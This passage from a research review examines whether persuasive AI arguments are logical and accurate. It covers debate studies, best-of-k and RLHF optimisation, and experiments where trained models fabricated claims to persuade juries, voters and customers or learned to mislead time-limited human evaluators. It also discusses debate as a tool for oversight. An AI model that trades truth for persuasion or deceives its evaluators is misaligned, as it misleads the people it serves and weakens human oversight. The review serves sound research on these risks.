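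A win is closer to persuasiveness than to logic in one respect, since it requires the opponent to do something in response to the argument. But it doesn't measure changes in belief. The debaters were defending assigned positions, and Prakken points out that commitments need not match beliefs. His example is a defendant who publicly maintains his innocence while knowing he is guilty.

The study still supports the narrower conclusion that a debater who sounds persuasive in an excerpt may not be good at getting opponents to give in. The nine models' lead in the ratings also looks reliable for these debaters. Left-wing and right-wing raters produced similar rankings, although the overlap is partly automatic because each group's answers also count towards the overall ranking. But the study covered only one topic, student debaters and models that are now old. It can't show whether current models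 reason worse than they write, or how they would compare with experts.

### Argument structure and real changes of mind

PERSUASIO's raters only judged who sounded persuasive. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) used discussions from Reddit's change-my-view forum, so it could compare a formal score with whether somebody was actually persuaded.

The method maps which statements in a discussion support or attack one another. Each statement has an initial strength, which rises with strong support and falls with strong attacks. The study used the resulting strengths to predict which of 384 discussions had changed someone's mind.

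The best version had an AUC of 0.564, meaning that a randomly chosen successful discussion would score higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The confidence interval ran from 0.503 to 0.618, so the link between score and success may be close to zero. Giving better arguments a higher starting strength didn't consistently improve the predictions.

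This is weak evidence that well-supported arguments persuade more often. It may underestimate the link, because a map of supports and attacks leaves out much of what makes reasoning good. For example, a map can show that a rise in ticket sales supports cutting the fare, but not how strong that support is when the bridge is closed. Other features of the text matter too. In their study of the same forum, Chen and colleagues found that people gave more weight than models did to novelty and emotional engagement.

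### The same fallacy with more emotion

Researchers can isolate the effect of style by rewriting an argument without changing its logic. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner et al., 2025) used four models to produce 800 emotional versions of 200 short arguments from the LOGIC fallacy dataset. Some versions added a personal story or a vivid image, while others used loaded words, such as "tragically unhealthy" for "unhealthy". Three crowd workers then read each argument, labelled it with one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5.

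The share of arguments that readers labelled as fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%. Readers also became worse at naming the fallacy, and their F1 score fell by an average of 14.5%. The convincingness column below shows standard deviations above or below the average rating.

| Version | F1 for naming the fallacy | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Imagery | 0.505 | +0.012 |
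| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Storytelling | 0.468 | +0.096 |

Overall, emotional framing raised convincingness by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Loaded words and storytelling made fallacies about equally hard to name, but the arguments with loaded words were slightly less convincing than the originals.

Some of the drop in detection may have come from changes to the arguments themselves. In a preliminary check of eight models, the rewritten versions kept the original fallacy only 89% of the time. If a rewrite turns one fallacy into another, a reader who correctly names the new one is marked wrong. The main experiment used the models and techniques that preserved the reasoning best, so this problem was probably smaller there.

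The convincingness result also depends on the material. The average rating was 1.67, and 59% of ratings were the lowest possible. An emotional story may add little to an argument that readers already consider hopeless, but more to one they find plausible.

Readers rated arguments as more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment. Their F1 score for finding fallacies was 0.528 when they felt enjoyment, compared with 0.283 for fear and 0.337 for sadness. So readers who enjoyed an argument could be relatively good at finding its fallacy and still rate it as more convincing. These are only correlations, because the researchers couldn't assign emotions to readers, who often felt a different emotion from the one the argument was meant to evoke.

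### The same comment with a different author

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, kept the text the same and changed what they told readers about its author. Each of 505 American participants saw 32 comments on news articles, half of them containing a fallacy, and rated the logical accuracy of each from 1 to 5. The researchers told each of four groups something different about who had written the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. They told a fifth group nothing about the author. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

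The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same comments and labels. In this table, the gap is the average rating of comments without a fallacy minus that of comments with one. A larger gap means the evaluator distinguished between them more clearly.

| Label | People: fallacy | People: no fallacy | People: gap | GPT-5.2: gap | Gemini: gap | Claude: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
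| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 1.28 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| No label | 2.40 | 3.87 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.74 |

The two labels that put a human first raised people's ratings of fallacious comments by almost a point but barely changed their ratings of the other comments. An ordinary halo effect would probably have raised both. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people read less carefully when they trusted the author. Participants who saw those two labels did spend about three minutes less on the evaluation and reported more trust in the commenter.

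This explanation doesn't easily explain why people who saw no label were as strict as those who thought an AI was the author, since readers of news comments would normally assume that a person wrote them. Perhaps many readers now suspect AI by default, or perhaps being told that a human wrote something reassures them more than assuming it.

The author label made no significant difference to any of the models' ratings in comparisons between individual labels. But without a label, people separated fallacious comments from the others more clearly than any of the three models did. Even with the AI label, the gap between people's ratings of fallacious and other comments was about twice as large as GPT-5.2's. A model could be a useful check on a reader who trusts an author too much, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer a model's judgement in general.

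The experiment shows that readers may rate an argument as logical partly because of who they think wrote it. It measured perceived logic, so it doesn't show whether anyone came to agree with the comments.

### Persuading without judging arguments well

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) tests whether a persuasive model can tell good arguments from bad ones, as it should if persuasion requires good logic. The study used 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In 28 of the debates with people, the model followed a set of formal debating rules similar to PERSUASIO's.

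Few of the people who debated a model said it had changed their minds, but listeners reported more change. The researchers turned the transcripts into audio and played them to three groups of five people. Those who didn't know that an AI was involved said they had changed their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew that at least one speaker was an AI. These figures are very uncertain because the groups were so small. The two groups that knew about the AI also showed no change when they rated their agreement before and after listening, so some listeners may have exaggerated how much their positions had changed.

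Five professional annotators and four models then judged the debates on, for example, whether each argument gave relevant reasons and who had won. On the questions about arguments, the annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.86 by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, and the best average was about 0.3. The models were also less consistent. They chose the side whose arguments they had scored higher as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

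de Wynter and Yuan concluded that the models could persuade people without understanding the debate. The results don't quite establish this, because the models that assessed the debates weren't the ones that had taken part. A model may also fail to apply a scoring guide for other reasons, and two of the four often didn't follow the requested format. The abstract of the version published in July 2026, by de Wynter and Yuan, is more careful and says that models are "unable to show comprehension" of features such as argument quality. All of these models are also old by now. The study does suggest that a model's success in debate is poor evidence that models of its kind can judge arguments.

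### When readers see no fallacy

The emotional-framing experiment provides the strongest sign that logic matters to readers. When readers found no fallacy in an argument, they rated it 0.905 standard deviations more convincing than average. The next most convincing category, circular arguments, was only 0.110 above average.

This may also explain why emotional framing raised convincingness so little. It increased the share of arguments in which readers saw no fallacy by about five percentage points. If missing a fallacy makes an argument about one standard deviation more convincing, the average should rise by about 0.05, close to the observed 0.04. Much of the larger drop in F1 probably came from readers who noticed a fallacy but misnamed it, and they would still have had a reason to reject the argument.

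However, all the arguments in that experiment came from a collection of fallacies, so "no fallacy" means only that the reader didn't see one. The same person also judged both whether an argument was convincing and whether it contained a fallacy. Someone who already agreed with the conclusion might have found the argument convincing and therefore looked less hard for a fallacy. The correlation can't show how much of the effect came from this and how much came from fallacies making arguments less convincing to readers who noticed them.

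This experiment and the one with author labels also asked people to assess the reasoning. In the label experiment, people were fairly good at this when they saw no label, so readers can respond to logical quality when asked to. They may pay much less attention to it when just reading a leaflet.

Changing one word in the budget argument would allow a more direct test. Its first premise is that the town can afford *any* measure that costs less than $500,000 a year. If "any" is changed to "only", the argument becomes invalid, because a measure might cost less than that and still be unaffordable. The two versions have the same conclusion and almost the same wording. Researchers could give each version to a different group, ask everyone to assume that the premises are true, and measure how much belief in the conclusion changes. If they also told half of each group to look for mistakes, they could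 see whether validity matters to readers who haven't been asked to check it.

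## What optimising for one standard does to the others

A loose connection between persuasiveness and accuracy matters little when people write arguments one at a time. It matters more when a developer generates many arguments and keeps those that score highest on one property, or trains a model to write similar ones. The chosen arguments will then differ from the rest in every property that tends to accompany a high score, including properties nobody measured.

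### Reward models and best-of-k selection

Developers train a reward model to predict a score, such as how far a message will move its reader's opinion. They can use it for best-of-k selection, in which a language model writes k candidate replies and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. They can also use it for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring replies more often.

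Suppose a model writes 12 versions of a leaflet about bus fares, a reward model scores how persuasive each one will be, and best-of-k selection keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest will on average be about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If accuracy is also normally distributed and has a linear correlation of r with the score, the selected leaflet's accuracy will on average be 1.63r standard deviations above the mean accuracy, or below it if r is negative. The table assumes that accuracy averages 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10.

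| Correlation r between score and accuracy | Shift in standard deviations | Average accuracy of the selected leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.81 | 71.9 |
| −0.2 | −0.33 | 76.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 80.0 |
| +0.2 | +0.33 | 83.3 |
| +0.5 | +0.81 | 88.1 |

Accuracy can fall even if nobody wants false leaflets and the reward model was given no information about truth. This can happen when features that raise the score, such as long lists of statistics, also tend to come with mistakes.

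The same formula applies to persuasion, because the reward model only predicts it. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the leaflets' real effects, selection raises real persuasiveness by about 0.49 standard deviations, not 1.63. The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 20 has a predicted score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

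Reinforcement learning can go much further because it changes which candidates the model writes. Its effects are also harder to predict, because a correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy among ordinary leaflets may disappear or reverse among the unusual leaflets that a heavily trained model produces.

### Persuasion and accuracy across 19 models

The largest study of this trade-off is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. Across its three experiments, 42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, they chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average.

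In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others gave it a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The information prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both did worse than the basic prompt.

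The researchers also used two methods to train models to persuade. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, models learned to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had moved opinion more than expected. In the second, a reward model (a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations) picked the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
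|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to two Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning the same Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference seems to come from OpenAI's later training. By comparison, the researchers estimate that using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training would add 1.6 points of persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points.

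The reward model raised the small Llama 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained extensively. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar. That fits the arithmetic above, because a gain of a given number of standard deviations is small when the standard deviation is small.

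The information prompt reduced accuracy the most. With the other prompts, 78% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, but with the information prompt only 62% were. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

These percentages understate the increase in false information. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. If we take the figures as 25 and 10, the prompt about doubled the number of accurate claims per conversation, from roughly 8 to 16, but more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from roughly 2 to 9 or 10.

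Fine-tuning on examples of successful persuasion is the exception, since it made the Llama models more accurate without making them significantly more persuasive. One possible reason is that the researchers left out conversations by most of the smaller models when choosing the examples. Among models with the same training, larger ones made more accurate claims, so the Llama models may have learned to be more accurate from the larger models' conversations.

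### Why the persuasive models made more false claims

The drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, so optimising for persuasion selects for them. Or they may be a by-product of information density. A model that has to produce 25 facts about bus fares may start with those it can reproduce reliably, then add others that it gets partly wrong or makes up.

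Information density predicted persuasion. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies themselves had trained.

To test whether false claims themselves increase persuasion, the researchers told Llama 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of optimising for persuasion.

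It is weak evidence, because the instruction hardly changed what the model said. If a conversation contained ten claims, a drop of 2.5 percentage points would mean one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were very persuasive, so few of them probably wouldn't make a detectable difference.

In a second, more informative analysis, the researchers compared all the experimental conditions and estimated the effect of inaccurate claims while holding the total number of claims constant. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each extra inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more. Accurate claims therefore seemed to account for nearly all of the gain. The researchers found no advantage from inaccurate claims in any of the experiments. But these are comparisons between conditions, and models that make many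 mistakes may also be worse persuaders for other reasons.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) found something similar when AI agents competed to win bids. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5 deceive more often but didn't improve its win rate.

If inaccuracy is mostly a by-product, a developer could remove false claims without losing much persuasiveness. Suppose a fact-checking program rejects 6 of the 12 candidate leaflets, and the rejected ones are no more or less persuasive than the others. The best of the remaining 6 will be about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.63, so the developer keeps 78% of the gain. Writing 24 candidates and rejecting half would recover the rest. If the false claims themselves persuaded people, every check would make the leaflets less persuasive, and a company competing for customers would have a reason to skip it.

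This remedy should work best when there is good evidence for the position. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to use only true claims weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories much more than its arguments against them. The positions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were ordinary policies, and a model could find real evidence for most of them.

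### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the chatbot may learn to sound right even when it is wrong.

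*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this on models that are now obsolete. Some models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, while another wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. To imitate such judgements, the researchers rewarded the programming model based only on whether each program passed its two simplest tests.

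Training raised people's approval rate for answers by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. The share of correct answers barely changed. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. For example, they accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

The researchers read some of the arguments from before and after training. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and its invented evidence was more convincing. Some of its arguments contained subtle causal fallacies instead of obvious ones. The study didn't count these fallacies, so we can't tell whether the model's reasoning got worse or its flaws only became harder to notice.

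Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program cut the reading task's passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

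When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study, so people may still have been misled in the original experiment. But the result suggests that training on approval can improve accuracy when the reward model has enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the calculation above, restoring the passages probably raised r from about zero to a positive number.

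### Training to win customers, votes and jurors

Outside the laboratory, a company is likely to train models on sales or clicks, so the reward won't depend on whether a message is true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning messages. GPT-4o then checked each message against the product description, candidate biography or news article it was based on.

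The table shows results for models that were also trained to predict the audience's comments. The second column shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50%, in points | False or misleading before training | False or misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
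| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media reported in the paper's summary is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen. This is a real problem, although most of the posts still contained no disinformation. The sales results are weaker than they sound, since a 14% rise in deceptive marketing by Llama amounts to three or four more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. Competition doesn't always reduce accuracy, as Llama's social-media posts became more successful and less false.

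El and Zou also tested one of the gains with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 56% of 925 comparisons. The study didn't test whether participants preferred the more misleading pitches.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used more intensive training and found a much larger increase in false claims. The experiment drew on records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three messages to persuade a larger Qwen model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

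When a juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that estimate by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. For the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor, the average increase rose from 37 points to 86. Fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they sold houses or gave nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

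Fabrication seemed to help persuade the juror in this experiment. Of the 42 persuasive strategies that Wei and colleagues tracked, false information was among those most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, even after they allowed for differences between cases. This conflicts with the by-product explanation, but differences between the settings could account for the conflict. A chatbot arguing for a policy can draw on further true facts, whereas a prosecutor with a short list of evidence soon runs out. A simulated juror may also be more credulous than a person.

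Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes rather than lies. When asked whether the invented claims were true, later versions of the models wrongly accepted more of them than earlier versions did. But a model taught to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at identifying them when asked, and still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before when arguing.

Subtracting from the reward for each misleading or coercive tactic worked better, reducing the number of these tactics by more than half. It also limited the gain in persuasion to about 27%, compared with 76% or more without the penalty, though the two figures come from different starting prompts. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, while distortions of the facts were harder to remove. The same Qwen model played the juror, assigned the penalties and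 counted the remaining tactics, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to avoid what that model could detect.

The amount and type of training matter too. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in how often models deceived after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, half the number used in the trial experiment. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested models on 835 Americans. Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments raised its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing.

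That result is roughly the reverse of the one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where fine-tuning did little and the reward model helped. One explanation is that Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model trained on conspiracy websites, which had more to learn from well-written arguments than an ordinary chatbot would. They measured only changes in attitude, so the effect on the texts' accuracy is unknown.

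### Training for correct answers

Optimising for correctness can make an argument harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the solutions became harder for people to check in a limited time. The reward did not depend on clarity, so a solution could skip steps or use odd notation and still earn it by ending with the right number.

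The researchers then added a checker, a smaller model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained one version of the solver to write correct solutions that the checker accepted and another to write wrong solutions that it also accepted, and they kept retraining the checker on both. People became better at judging the first solver's work, even though no person had taken part in the training. However, that solver was somewhat less accurate than one trained only to get correct answers.

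When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models based on the true answers instead of imitated human judgements, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. But a solution that doesn't mislead can still be hard to read, and a reader who can't follow it may refuse to accept it.

Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that can be the sides of a right-angled triangle. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A program can check every step, but nobody could read it all in a lifetime. It persuades mathematicians because they trust the program and the people who wrote it, but it gives them little idea of why the result is true.

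Optimising for validity alone would also not make arguments more accurate. If a developer rewarded a model whenever a theorem prover accepted its argument, the easiest way for the model to earn the reward would be to fill every gap in the reasoning with an added premise, true or not. The developer would have to check separately whether the premises were true.

### When persuasive debaters help the truth

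Competition between persuaders can improve a judge's accuracy if the judge hears both sides. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Two copies of a model with access to the passage argued for different answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who could not read it. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for the weaker models.

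The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, partly by best-of-k selection, and the judges became more accurate even though the debaters were not rewarded for being right.

For example, suppose judges rate the average argument for the right answer at 60 out of 100 and the average argument for the wrong answer at 55. Each side writes 12 candidates and uses the one rated highest. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 6 points for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, selection raises the right answer's average rating by 9.8 points and the wrong answer's by 4.9. The gap grows from 5 points to about 10. If both standard deviations are 6 points, the gap stays at 5, and if the wrong answer's is 9 instead, the gap almost disappears.

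So debate needs conditions that limit how convincing the wrong side can become. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a program marked which quotations came from the passage, so the judge could spot invented ones. Each debater could also point out what the other had left out. Chandna and colleagues note that, unlike the judges, the reward model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues evaluated one argument at a time and had no way to check quotations. This may be why greater persuasiveness didn't bring greater accuracy in that experiment, even though the questions were much the same.

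Later tests have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to one AI adviser. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told people that an AI was right most of the time and tested simple ways to help them check its answers. None had an overall advantage, though showing people arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong.

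Debate is easiest to test on questions with one right answer and a short text that settles them. A council debating bus fares has no such text, and both sides can cite real figures. Selecting better debaters might then help the council notice a relevant fact, such as a closed bridge, or it might only make both sides' arguments more persuasive.

### Persuasion training and formal validity

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, trained a model to persuade and then measured whether its conclusions followed from its premises. Wen and colleagues described fallacies in individual arguments without counting them. Wei and colleagues recorded how often the prosecutor used a "logical appeal", and found that such appeals were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But that label describes a style of argument, which an invalid argument can also have. PERSUASIO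 ranked debaters under formal rules, but it didn't train any of them or check their inferences.

Researchers could start with best-of-k selection, which takes little compute. A model would write 12 deductive arguments for each of several hundred conclusions from a fixed set of premises, and a theorem prover would mark each argument as valid or invalid. A reward model trained on real changes of opinion would then pick the most persuasive argument from each set of 12. If 70% of all the arguments were valid but only 60% of the selected ones were, selecting for persuasion would have lowered the share of valid arguments by 10 percentage points. Fixing the premises would prevent the model from making a bad inference formally valid by adding an assumption.
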